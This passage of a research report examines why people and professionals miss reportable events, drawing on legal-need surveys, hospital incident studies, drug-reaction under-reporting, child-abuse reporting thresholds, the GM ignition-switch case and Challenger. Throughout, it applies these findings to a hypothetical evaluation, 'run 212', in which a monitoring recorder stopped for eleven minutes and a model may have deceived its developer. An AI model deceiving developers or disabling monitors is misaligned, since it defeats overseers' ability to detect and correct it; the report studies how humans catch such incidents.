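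Respondents also said they would get help from a lawyer in 55.7% of the scenarios. In the Ministry of Justice's 2023 survey of what people actually did, however, 24% of people with a problem got legal or professional help as their most formal step, including help from charities and local councils, and another 12% used a formal process such as a court or mediation. The two studies cover different countries and problems, but Balmer and colleagues themselves caution that vignettes may not predict what people do.

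### Why the gap does not measure the effect of asking

One simple explanation for the difference between the panel survey's 11% and the experiment's 78.4% is that people recognise legal problems well enough, but only when asked. Other studies show the same broad pattern. If this explanation held for engineers, a company could find many more reportable events just by adding a question to its bug-report form.

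| Study | What people judged | Share seen as legal |
|---|---|---|
| Panel survey, England and Wales, 2010 and 2012 | Their own problems | 10% and 11% |
| Ministry of Justice survey, 2014–15 | Their own problems, at the outset | 25% |
| Ministry of Justice survey, 2023 | Their own problems, at the outset | 11% |
| Legal Services Board survey, 2023 | Their own contentious issues | 15% |
| Australian survey, 2019 | 60 scenarios | 44 of 60 on average (73%) |
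| Consumer experiment, England and Wales, 2022 | 10 legal scenarios | 86% without training |
| American experiment, 2026 | 3 scenarios each | 78% |

The gap between the studies of scenarios and the studies of real problems can't be used to measure the effect of the question, because the studies differ in too many ways. The American respondents judged money disputes with institutions or over an inheritance, while the British respondents' problems included noisy neighbours and disappointing purchases. The panel survey offered several labels besides "legal", whereas the experiment asked only whether the matter was legal, and some people tend to say yes to such questions.

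The scenarios also stated that there was a problem and whose error had caused it, so naming and blaming were largely complete before the respondent answered. A person with a real problem often has only a symptom. The engineer on run 212 had an eleven-minute gap, and nobody had told her who or what had caused it.

Nationality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the English and Welsh consumers in the table scored even higher than the Americans. In its surveys, the Ministry of Justice asked people whether they had seen their problem as legal when it first began. They were therefore recalling what they thought before any researcher had asked, which is closer to the engineer's situation.

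An experiment to measure the effect of asking would have to hold everything else constant. For example, two groups of engineers could read the same log and say what they would do next, with one group first answering whether the event might be reportable. The difference between the groups' escalation rates would be the effect of the question. Until someone runs such an experiment, the gap is a good reason to try a prompt, but it can't be used to estimate how much a prompt would help.

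### Can a short lesson teach recognition?

Companies often respond to a new legal duty with a training module. Scopelliti and Estes (2023), in *Legal Education and Empowerment Interventions to Improve Low-SES Consumers’ Access to Justice*, tested a similar approach, a five-minute online lesson on recognising legal matters, for the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. They randomly divided 812 people with household incomes below £30,000 into three groups. Two groups (538 people in total) took the lesson before a test, and the third (274 people) took the lesson only after the test.

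The lesson defined a legal matter as any issue that the law can resolve, and listed areas where the law protects people, such as housing and employment. It advised readers that if something seemed like the sort of thing there would be a law about, it was probably a legal matter. Readers had to answer a question correctly before moving on to the next point.

The test contained 20 scenarios, one legal and one non-legal from each of ten areas of law. In the legal housing scenario, a landlord ignored complaints about wet stairs until the tenant fell and injured an ankle. In the non-legal one, the landlord refused to replace an uncomfortable sofa. Without the non-legal scenarios, a person who answered "legal" every time would get a perfect score.

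| | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Legal scenarios correctly called legal (hits) | 85.8% | 89.3% |
| Non-legal scenarios wrongly called legal (false alarms) | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| Correct answers out of 20 | 17.5 | 17.4 |

The lesson made people more willing to say "legal" but no better at telling the two kinds of scenario apart. Signal detection theory, the method behind the test, separates discrimination from the threshold, which is how much it takes before a person says "legal". Its measure of discrimination, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. The group averages give a d′ of about 2.33 without the lesson and 2.28 with it, so the lesson lowered the threshold but hardly changed discrimination.

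Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. The test classed a homeless 17-year-old's need for a place to live as a non-legal matter, although English councils have legal duties towards homeless teenagers of that age. Everyone in the study had read a short definition of a legal matter at the start, so the experiment shows only what the lesson added to that definition. The definition may partly explain the high scores without the lesson.

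Scopelliti and Estes also conclude that the lesson helped people recognise legal matters in their own lives, but the evidence for this is thin. Among those who took the lesson, the share who reported a legal matter in the past four years rose from 60.4% before the lesson to 64.7% after the test. In the comparison group, it went from 68.6% to 69.0%. The groups already differed at the start, their final figures did not differ significantly (p = 0.22), and Scopelliti and Estes report no test of whether one group changed more than the other.

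They argue that a few more false alarms are acceptable if people miss fewer legal problems. That is reasonable for a consumer, who loses little by asking an advice charity an unnecessary question. It is less clearly reasonable for a company where someone must read every flag. Half the scenarios in the test were legal problems, but only a tiny share of the anomalies in an evaluation log will be reportable, so a lower threshold for flagging them would add far more false alarms than correct flags.

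A second five-minute lesson covered where to get legal help and how to pay for it. Respondents imagined that their employer had sacked them for asking for flexible hours. Of the whole sample, 92.2% recognised this as a legal matter, but only 62.6% of those who had not yet taken the second lesson said they would take legal action, compared with 78.2% of those who had. Everyone who had taken the second lesson had also taken the first, compared with about half of the others, so the second lesson may not account for the whole difference. The answers are also stated intentions, given within minutes of the lesson. Still, the result suggests that people can recognise a legal matter and do nothing about it because they don't know where to take it.

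### From claimants to engineers

None of these studies tested engineers or events at AI companies, so applying them to run 212 needs some justification. The respondents were mostly thinking about their own money, homes and jobs, and whether to seek a remedy. An engineer who flags an event gets no remedy, and her flag may cause trouble for her employer. Her company also has in-house lawyers.

Engineers should show the same tendency to put a problem under a familiar, non-legal heading, and it may well be stronger among them. Balmer and colleagues suggest that people may see less law in areas where other specialists, such as accountants or human resources staff, already deal with the problems. Software companies already deal with odd events through a bug tracker, which gives each one a category and a person to fix it. People also tend to handle new problems the way they handled earlier ones,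 according to the Legal Services Board's summary. An engineer who has closed a dozen tickets about crashed recorders will probably file the next crash as a ticket too.

The effect of stakes is also likely to carry over to AI developers, because it appears in different countries and with different methods. In Australia, Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues (2019), in *Law… What is it Good For?*, found that people were more likely to see the law as relevant when a workplace injury was more severe, in otherwise identical scenarios. This suggests that developers are less likely to recognise a near miss as a legal matter. Run 212 hurt nobody, so it lacked the visible harm that makes people think of the law, even though California's deception category could cover it.

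Engineers will probably also guess at the rules from what is normal around them. According to a summary by Ulster University, people in a British study of legal knowledge answered only 34% of questions about consumer law correctly, worse than chance, and their mistakes matched what shops usually do. Shops often give refunds that the law does not require, so customers assume it does. Other research that Denvir and colleagues review found that employees judged whether an employer had broken the law by whether it had behaved fairly. An engineer who relied on custom or fairness would misjudge run 212, because her team treats recorder crashes as routine and nobody has been treated unfairly.

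The finding about the advice sector suggests that a company could avoid this problem by giving engineers a place to report anything odd about a monitor, with no mention of law or compliance. The Australian researchers recommend something related, "problem noticers" who work in non-legal settings and spot legal problems for other people. The survey evidence for a general reporting channel is indirect, however. It shows that people used general advice services equally often whether or not they saw their problem as legal, and only 5% used them in either case.

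The link between recognising a legal issue and using a lawyer is probably not the same size for engineers. In the Ministry of Justice's 2023 survey, 30% gave cost as a reason for not using a lawyer, rising to 49% among the poorest households. An engineer pays nothing to ask a company lawyer, so once she suspects a legal issue she may be much more likely to pass it on than the panel survey's 19% suggests.

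Self-interest discourages engineers from seeing an event as a legal matter. A tenant who coughs every night has a reason to keep looking for the cause, but an engineer whose second run worked perfectly has none. If she does become suspicious, the fault may lie with a colleague or with her own code. The American experiment found no clear effect of fault alone, but its respondents were imagining a debt and had no manager or career to consider, so it is weak evidence that employees will readily see a legal issue in something that could embarrass their employer.

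Technical skill could help or hinder engineers in recognising a legal matter. They are better than the public at noticing that a log looks wrong, and in Australia people with more qualifications saw the law as relevant more often. But someone who knows many harmless reasons for a recorder to stop can more easily explain away missing records. Engineers may also not know the law in their field. Pleasence and Balmer cite studies in which health and education professionals did not fully know the law that governed their own work.

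The 11% and 78.4% figures apply only to the people they came from, and neither estimates the chance that an engineer will interpret a reportable event correctly. Doctors and teachers who must report suspected abuse are a closer match for engineers than consumers are because, like engineers, they come across the evidence at work and report it for someone else's benefit.

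## Why professionals with a duty to report miss reportable events

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists fail to report most of the events that their reporting systems are meant to collect. Researchers found this by looking for the same events independently, usually in patient records. There is good evidence on how many reports are missing but weaker evidence on why, because it mostly comes from people explaining after the fact why they or others did not report.

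### What American hospitals captured

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, must "track medical errors and adverse patient events". Most rely on incident reporting systems, in which staff write up what went wrong. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined how much harm these systems capture.

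The investigators started from patients rather than incident reports, drawing a random sample of 780 from the million or so Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that was absent on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days, and passed 420 cases to physicians. The physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The investigators then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether its incident system had a record of it. Hospitals replied about 293 of the events.

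Staff had reported 40 of them, from which HHS OIG estimated a national capture rate of 14%. For each of the other 253, hospital administrators said whether they would have expected staff to see the event as reportable. They thought that staff had probably not seen it that way in 62% of all events. In another 25%, staff commonly reported that type of event but had not done so this time. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

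| Why staff probably did not see the event as reportable | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| No perceptible error caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| It happens frequently in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared only after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
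| The hospital gave no reason | 2% |

Several of these reasons would apply to run 212, which involved no visible error, caused no apparent harm and looked like something that happens all the time.

Reporting varied widely by type of event. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a single moment and is often a focus of hospital safety work, while an infection develops over days and is common enough that staff get used to it.

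The severity of the harm seems to have made little difference to whether staff reported it. They reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, and the reporting rates for serious and temporary harm did not differ significantly. The patients whose deaths went unreported included four who bled after receiving blood-thinning drugs. Members of the public were more likely to see a problem as legal when more was at stake, but staff don't appear to have shown a similar tendency when reporting.

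The explanations in the table are administrators' guesses about what their staff had thought roughly two years earlier. Hospitals may have lost some reports or held them back to protect confidentiality, in which case the true capture rate was higher than 14%.

In RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, a critic disputes what the inspector general counts as harm, citing a stroke patient who could not swallow. Staff rightly gave the patient a feeding tube, the patient then developed pneumonia, and the investigators counted this as harm. A nurse in that position has noticed the pneumonia and knows what caused it, but doesn't think a known risk of good care belongs in an incident system. Some of the 62% must be disagreements of this kind, particularly the events that staff regarded as expected side effects. Settling them would take a clearer definition rather than sharper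 observation.

### The follow-up in 2025

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) again found that hospitals missed many harm events, often because they "applied narrow definitions of harm". According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had no record of 49%, and the investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, which leaves about 35% that they had definitely captured.

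TechTarget interpreted the drop in missed events from 86% to 49% as a sign that hospitals had improved. They may have, but the newer study also counted events as captured if they appeared in other surveillance systems, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

The percentages published for each reason also have different bases. The 62% in the first study was a share of all events, equal to about 72% of the missed ones. In the second study, staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of missed cases, and in 18% the hospital did not usually record such events. Periop Leader (2025), a newsletter for surgical managers, adds that in 20% staff could not tell the harm apart from the patient's illness, and that in 8% they had expected the hospital's systems to flag it. Failures of recognition account for between 46% and more than 80% of the missed events, depending on whether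 they include hospital practice and harm that looked like illness.

The 8% is small, but it matters to companies that use automated monitors, because an engineer who assumes that anything serious would have set off an alert has less reason to think about a gap in a log.

Even when hospitals captured patient harm events internally, they seldom reported them to the authorities, according to a companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare). Hospitals have to report only certain types of harm externally, so many of these omissions may have been lawful.

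### Side effects that clinicians do not report

Drug regulators rely on clinicians to report suspected side effects (adverse drug reactions) because clinical trials are too small to reveal the rare ones. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, clinicians had failed to report 94% of them, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Reporting was only a little better in studies of particular drugs with known serious reactions, where the median was 85% unreported.

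Making reporting compulsory does not seem to be enough to get events reported. Swiss law requires health professionals to report drug reactions that are serious or previously unknown. But *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) cites a Swiss study covering eight years in which only 5% of hospital admissions related to drug reactions were reported, and only 12% of the deaths in hospital that followed.

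Two reviews have collected the reasons clinicians give for not reporting adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 studies. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) covered 44 studies published since 2016.

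| Reason for not reporting | García-Abeijon: studies naming it | García-Abeijon: average share of respondents | Ishaqui: studies naming it | Ishaqui: median share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 86% | 38% | 100% | 41% |
| Lack of time (in the older review, also procrastination and forgetting) | 85% | 33% | 48% | 55% |
| Fear of blame or legal trouble (in the older review, legal trouble only) | 29% | 20% | 68% | 27% |
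| Doubt about what caused the reaction | 34% | 34% | 2% | not given |

Lack of knowledge came up as a reason for not reporting in 56 of 65 studies (86%). That is a share of studies, not of clinicians, and researchers could find this reason only if they asked about it or let participants raise it.

"Lack of knowledge" is also a very broad heading. García-Abeijon and colleagues use it for clinicians who cannot recognise a reaction, those who don't know where to send a report, and those who believe that only serious reactions need to be reported. Only some of these problems concern recognition in the sense used here.

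Doubt about causation appears in a third of the studies in the older review but in only one of the 44 in the newer one. Clinicians are unlikely to have stopped having such doubts, so the reviewers probably filed similar answers under different headings. The older review has a separate category for clinicians who fear looking ridiculous if they report a suspicion, or who report only when they are sure, and 45% of its studies mention this. An engineer who won't report a stopped recorder until she can prove that the model stopped it is in much the same position. Drug-safety systems ask clinicians to report while they are still in doubt, because a regulator with many weak reports may see a pattern that no single clinician can.

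Some of this non-reporting is correct under the rules. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a survey in which 76% of physicians gave as a reason for not reporting that the reaction was already well known, and 71% that it was trivial. Under a duty like the Swiss one, professionals do not have to report a reaction that is both mild and well known.

Strobel and colleagues also surveyed 1,108 Swiss physicians and pharmacists. Of these, 55% wanted clearer information about which reactions to report, and 45% said they had never suspected or diagnosed an adverse drug reaction, although the typical respondent had graduated 20 years earlier. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite estimates that such reactions cause 3.5% to 10% of hospital admissions, so many of these clinicians must have encountered one. The 45% figure suggests that clinicians often fail to recognise reactions,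 but it may not be safe to take literally. More pharmacists said they had reported a reaction (147) than said they had suspected one (118), so some respondents evidently understood the question more narrowly. Only about 2% of Swiss physicians took part, and those who did were probably more interested in drug safety than most.

### How likely is a "reasonable suspicion"?

Professionals who notice an event must still decide how sure they need to be before reporting it. American doctors face this question when they see an injured child, because most states require them to report suspected abuse. Lawyers generally take the threshold to be "reasonable suspicion".

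In *Reasonable suspicion*, Levi and Brown (2005) asked paediatricians in Pennsylvania what the phrase meant to them, and 1,249 (61%) replied. Levi and Brown asked them to imagine that they had examined a child whose injury might be the result of abuse, and had gathered all the information they could. They then asked how probable abuse would have to be before the paediatricians' suspicion became reasonable.

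| Probability of abuse required | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 35% |
| 40% to 50% | 25% |
| 60% to 70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

Suppose they all saw the same child and agreed that the chance of abuse was 55%. Going by these answers, 60% would report. If they all put the chance at 38%, 35% would report.

Levi and Brown also asked the question in terms of rank. Doctors often list the possible explanations for an injury from most to least likely, and the paediatricians said how high abuse would have to be on that list. It had to be first or second for 12% of them and third or fourth for 41%, while 47% would accept fifth or lower. Many of the same people had required a probability of 50% or 60%, which is incompatible with a low rank. If abuse is fourth on the list, three other explanations are at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed 25%. In all, 85% of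 the paediatricians gave two contradictory answers.

Levi and Brown found no link between experience and respondents' answers, whether they compared trainees with senior doctors or people who often reported abuse with those who seldom did. Levi and Whitehead (2008), in *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting*, found a similar spread of answers among members of an international honour society for child abuse specialists. *Mandated reporting thresholds for community professionals* also found a similar spread in a survey of 1,233 other people with a duty to report.

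These results bear on the "reasonable belief" that can start the 72-hour deadline in Illinois and New York. If five engineers read the ticket with the second log from run 212, all thought it 55% likely that the model had deceived its developer, and their thresholds for reporting varied as much as the paediatricians' did, three would raise the alarm and two would move on. Whether the event reached the lawyers would depend on which engineer happened to read the ticket. A court would later apply its own standard, which the company could not have learned by asking its most experienced people.

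The exact numbers warrant some caution. The paediatricians were answering an abstract question, and people who contradict themselves about probabilities may not use them when assessing a real child, so their behaviour could vary more or less than their answers. "Belief" may also suggest a higher threshold than "suspicion". Levi's own remedy, described in Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, is to give reporters a ballpark probability. He expects "better agreement — not perfect, but better", which seems plausible but is a prediction, not a result.

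### Do professionals stay silent because reporting costs them?

A competing explanation is that professionals know what they ought to report but keep quiet because reporting takes time and may bring blame or a lawsuit. If so, clearer triggers will achieve little, and AI developers should spend their money on protecting the people who report and reducing the work it takes.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that lack of time and fear of blame or legal trouble discourage professionals from reporting. Lack of time had the highest median among the main barriers that Ishaqui and colleagues compared, at 55% of respondents, compared with 41% for lack of knowledge. Fear of blame or legal trouble came up in 72% of the studies they reviewed from high-income countries and 65% of those from elsewhere. In the Swiss survey, 43% of respondents thought that reporting took too long and 24% had legal concerns.

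In the Swiss survey, Strobel and colleagues also asked whether respondents would report a reaction caused by a medication error. Of the 1,020 who answered, 22% said they would report it only anonymously and 12% would not report it at all. The question stated the cause, so failure to recognise the event cannot explain their reluctance.

Nursing homes did not report 43% of the falls that seriously injured residents on Medicare and put them in hospital, according to a September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page. A fall that puts someone in hospital is hard to overlook, so staff not noticing the falls could explain very little of this figure. Poor paperwork could explain part of it.

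Lack of time is the most ambiguous item on this list. A nurse who recognises a reaction but doesn't have time to fill in the form would tick "lack of time" in a survey, and so would one who is too busy to check the chart properly and never recognises the reaction. Neither is concealing anything.

The two explanations make different predictions. If burden and fear keep people from reporting, they should be able to identify the unreported events in an anonymous test, and they should report more when offered protection or payment, even if they learn nothing new. If they fail to recognise events, they should do badly in the anonymous test, and the unreported events should be concentrated among those that are slow, common or ambiguous, regardless of who might be blamed. The best experiment would give some staff a clear list of reportable events, some legal protection, some both and some neither,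 and then compare their reports with an independent review of the records. None of the studies described here ran such an experiment.

The 2012 hospital study comes closest to testing whether fear of blame is the main reason events go unreported. The same hospitals, with the same workloads and lawyers, captured every fall but almost none of the catheter events. If fear were the main cause, we would expect staff to hide falls too. The comparison is not conclusive, because the patient and family usually know about a fall, so hiding it would be pointless.

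The administrators' sorting is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were answering a federal inspector and it is more comfortable to say that staff didn't realise than that they kept quiet. None of the reasons in the published table amounts to concealment. Still, the sorting would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion. Deliberate silence would explain more than half of the unreported events only if it accounted for all of the 25% and about three in ten of the events in the 62%.

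The surveys of clinicians don't rely on administrators to speak for others, but respondents may be more willing to admit ignorance than fear. Most of the surveys ask about reporting in general rather than about a particular event, and Ishaqui and colleagues point out that few studies connect the barriers people name with how often they actually report.

On balance, non-recognition is probably the largest single reason why hospital staff fail to report. But it would be a mistake to conclude from 62% and 25% that curing it would do two and a half times as much good as getting people to report what they already recognise. Together, the events that staff reported and the unreported events of a familiar type made up 38% of the total. Staff reported a little over a third of those, and the two fractions multiply to give the overall rate:

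0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14

If staff recognised every event as reportable but kept reporting recognised events at the current rate, the hospitals would capture 37% of events. They would capture 38% if staff reported every event of the types they already recognise. The two remedies would therefore help about equally, and either one alone would leave most of the harm unreported. Failures of recognition account for more of the losses mainly because staff have to recognise an event before they can decide whether to report it.

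This calculation assumes that staff would report newly recognised events as often as familiar ones. It also assumes that staff recognised every event of a familiar type, though they may have missed some. Administrators suspected that familiar events went unreported because staff lacked time or believed a colleague would file the report. An AI company could easily have the second problem, since dozens of people may be able to see the same log.

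### Training, payment and clearer wording

Intervention studies are more informative than surveys. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several in which workshops or lectures led clinicians to report more drug reactions. The improvement faded over time, so they recommend regular refreshers. They also cite studies in which payment raised reporting. These results support both explanations of silence, that clinicians don't recognise reportable events and that they lack motivation to report them, but neither kind of study isolates its cause. Workshops teach staff what to report but also show them that their employer cares about reporting, and payment gives people a reason to look harder for reactions as well as to report those they notice.

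In the Swiss survey, training on the legal duty, on the procedure and on the kinds of reaction to report were each associated with 28% higher odds of having reported a reaction. Causation may run the other way, since people who care about drug safety are more likely to take such training and to remember it. For child abuse, the bibliography in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Maltreatment* (2024) lists a randomised trial of a course for people with a duty to report. The trial measured knowledge and attitudes, which may not lead to more reports.

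Nobody has properly tested clearer definitions in hospitals, although the idea is old. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals for its 2012 study, and none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. The office recommended that two federal agencies draw up a list of potentially reportable events, and both agreed. In 2025 it was still asking the same agencies to align their definitions of harm, and its website lists that recommendation as not implemented.

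American states word the duty to report child maltreatment differently, which allows a rough natural comparison. *Statutory threshold wording is associated with child maltreatment reporting* (2023) compared reports across states and territories. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor English, *Lower mandated reporting thresholds correlate to more reports*, states that ask for "suspicion" received more reports, but investigators confirmed a larger share in states that ask for "belief". States differ in many other ways, including how they train reporters and screen reports, so the wording may not be the cause.

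If it is, the effect resembles that of the five-minute lesson on legal matters, which made people readier to say "legal" but no more accurate. Taylor English concludes that states should aim for more confirmed reports, not simply more reports. But a high confirmation rate can mislead. Suppose one state receives 1,000 reports and confirms 20%, while another of the same size, with just as much abuse, receives 700 and confirms 25%. The second state has the higher rate, but it has found 175 abused children where the first found 200.

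Illinois and New York chose "belief" as the threshold for reporting AI incidents, which may reduce the number of weak reports their agencies receive. If a developer uses the same word in its instructions to engineers, they would have to meet this higher threshold just to raise a concern, before anyone has investigated.

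## How a company can hold the facts and not know that it must report

In a large company, the facts that make an event reportable are often spread across several people, and the problem may already have been labelled in a way that gives none of them a reason to put those facts together. General Motors took more than nine years to report a faulty ignition switch that could disable a car's airbags. For most of that time, the people deciding what to do about the switch did not consider it a safety problem. For the last 20 months, some of them did, but they still did not tell the regulator.

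### The ignition switch

The ignition key turned too easily in the Saturn Ion, on sale from 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt, on sale from 2004. A knock from the driver's knee could turn it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power.

GM's specification required the switch to have a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres. Early versions repeatedly failed to meet this requirement in tests, but the engineer in charge approved the switch anyway, according to a statement of facts that GM admitted and prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to find out what had gone wrong, told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014)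 that the colleagues who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn of the engineer's decision until 2013.

Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon complained of stalling. In October 2004 someone at GM opened a problem ticket about a key that could turn while the car was being driven. Internal slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) show that staff closed the ticket without action, under a code meaning "part met requirements". The part did not meet its requirements. The next month GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries, which it closed in March 2005 after engineers decided that none of the possible fixes made "an acceptable business case". The improvements GM rejected in this period included a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

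### Why "customer convenience" seemed right

Valukas's report to GM's board, as quoted by GM Authority (2014), a news site about the company, found that staff viewed the switch as a "customer convenience" issue because they reasoned that a driver whose engine had stalled could still steer to the side of the road. "Once so defined, the switch problem received less attention," Valukas wrote, in a passage quoted by CBS News. Engineers also weighed the cost of fixing it, which would have been irrelevant if they had classified it as a safety defect, because a carmaker has to fix those.

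To see the danger to the airbags, someone had to connect three facts:

1. The key could slip out of "Run" while the car was moving.
2. When it did, the car's electrical systems lost power.
3. The airbag module was one of those systems.

In February 2005, GM warned dealers in writing that an ignition key that took little effort to turn could cause stalls and "Loss of Electrical Systems". Some employees had understood since 2001 that the airbags would not work with the key in the position that caused a stall. But the engineers and managers who considered the stalls in 2004 and 2005 do not seem to have thought of the airbags.

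GM had a committee meant to catch such connections. It brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they could recognise when a fault affected other functions, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). In March 2005 the committee saw a presentation listing two "Best Solutions" to the key problem. It had the right mix of people, but they didn't ask what else the fault could do, perhaps because they were choosing between remedies for a fault that somebody else had already described.

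In July 2005, a 16-year-old driver died in a Cobalt whose airbags failed to deploy, and the car's recorder showed the key in "Accessory". In 2007, GM began tracking such crashes separately, as an airbag problem. In February of that year, a Wisconsin police officer wrote that the position of the ignition switch appeared to have prevented the airbags from deploying in a fatal crash, and the same connection appeared in an Indiana University report in April. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also missed the connection. It reviewed data on the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided each time that it had too little to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

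GM's staff finally connected the two files in 2012, after engineers visited a scrapyard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned, and a colleague got fish-weighing scales from a bait and tackle shop to measure the force. An electrical engineer then searched the old complaints, found a 2005 bulletin about the key, and reported the probable cause to his boss the next day.

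In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators could see that later cars did not have the problem, but because the part number was the same, they couldn't see why.

### Twenty months of silence

By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew they had a safety defect. A carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, but GM took 20 months, until February 2014. In the meantime, its staff kept the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, because they wanted a remedy, a supply of parts and a full explanation before facing the regulator and the press. GM also gave NHTSA misleading presentations about how promptly it handled defects. By 2015, it had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from deploying, including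 one death during those 20 months.

Under GM's internal rules, an employee could know about a defect without being able to report it. Only a committee of three vice presidents could decide on a recall, and no employee had authority to disclose a defect to NHTSA without that decision. The electrical engineer who worked out the cause could neither file a report nor make the finding that would oblige GM to file one. New York's AI law has a similar weakness where its reporting deadline starts from the company's determination that an incident occurred. NHTSA has long maintained, with support from a federal court in an earlier GM case, that a carmaker must also report when it should have determined that a defect exists.

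In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum. It also promised not to postpone recall meetings merely because it had not yet found a defect's precise cause or a remedy. A year later it forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case.

### Was it really a failure to recognise?

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejected this account of the early years. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the report "an elaborate whitewash" and argued that GM did not need to know about the airbags to recognise a safety defect, because stalling is itself one. Carmakers had issued more than 300 recalls over stalling, and GM had lost a court case on the point in 1976.

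The admitted facts partly support this argument. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts over a fault unrelated to the ignition switch and accepted that losing power steering was, on its own, a safety defect. Many of its staff had known since 2004 that the switch caused the same loss. During the first inquiry, the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance, who did not know about the airbag link, had argued that the switch was a potential safety problem because it cut the power steering, but his colleagues overruled him.

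A senior manager in the defect investigation group also had the word "stall" kept out of the 2005 bulletin to dealers so that it wouldn't attract NHTSA's attention. As a result, dealers who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin, and only about 430 customers ever received the key insert it recommended. NHTSA had agreed that not every stall was a safety issue, so the manager may sincerely have thought that this one wasn't. But he evidently feared that the regulator would disagree, and hiding something that may be reportable comes close to concealment even if the person hiding it believes it isn't reportable.

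Cost may also have influenced the classification. Valukas told the Senate that staff focused on cost because they had failed to see a safety defect. The inspector general for the government's bailout fund said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* that GM had chosen not to improve the key because of the cost. Both may be true, since engineers who know that every fix is expensive have a reason not to look hard for a danger that would require one. Valukas's explanation still fits the airbag evidence better, because GM's investigators spent months in 2011 and 2012 looking for a cause that the company had described to its dealers in 2005.

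GM also discouraged words that might have alerted someone. In training slides from January 2008, which NHTSA attached to its consent order, GM told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety", and to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem". The slides listed "This is a safety and security issue" among the comments that "do not help identify and solve problems". They came too late to explain the decisions of 2004 and 2005, and some of their advice was sound. A note that the wipers run for a few seconds and then stop for several minutes helps a mechanic more than "lawsuit waiting to happen". But if the person who sees the fault doesn't say that it is dangerous, somebody else has to make that judgement. The consent order required GM to disavow statements of this kind in its training.

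### How repeated anomalies become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how competent people come to treat warning signs as acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though it knew that hot gas could damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The seals failed and seven astronauts died. Engineers had first found such damage in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none.

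Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found an anomaly, formally acknowledged that it might be dangerous, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew and came back, and when the next flight brought more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Each time, they accepted a little more. In her account, nobody knowingly gambled with lives, and the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules.

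The same thing could happen to an evaluation team. Suppose the test plan says that the recorder must never stop. It stops for one minute, someone finds a full disk, and the team decides that short gaps don't affect the scores. A four-minute gap then seems only slightly longer than the one they accepted. When run 212 produces an eleven-minute gap, the engineer compares it with the four-minute gap because nobody remembers that the plan allowed no gaps at all.

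Even the Challenger case gives good reason to use the idea sparingly. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to launch, and their managers overruled them. Some readers see that as ordinary pressure from above. Vaughan replies that by then both sides were judging the evidence by standards that years of accepted damage had shaped.

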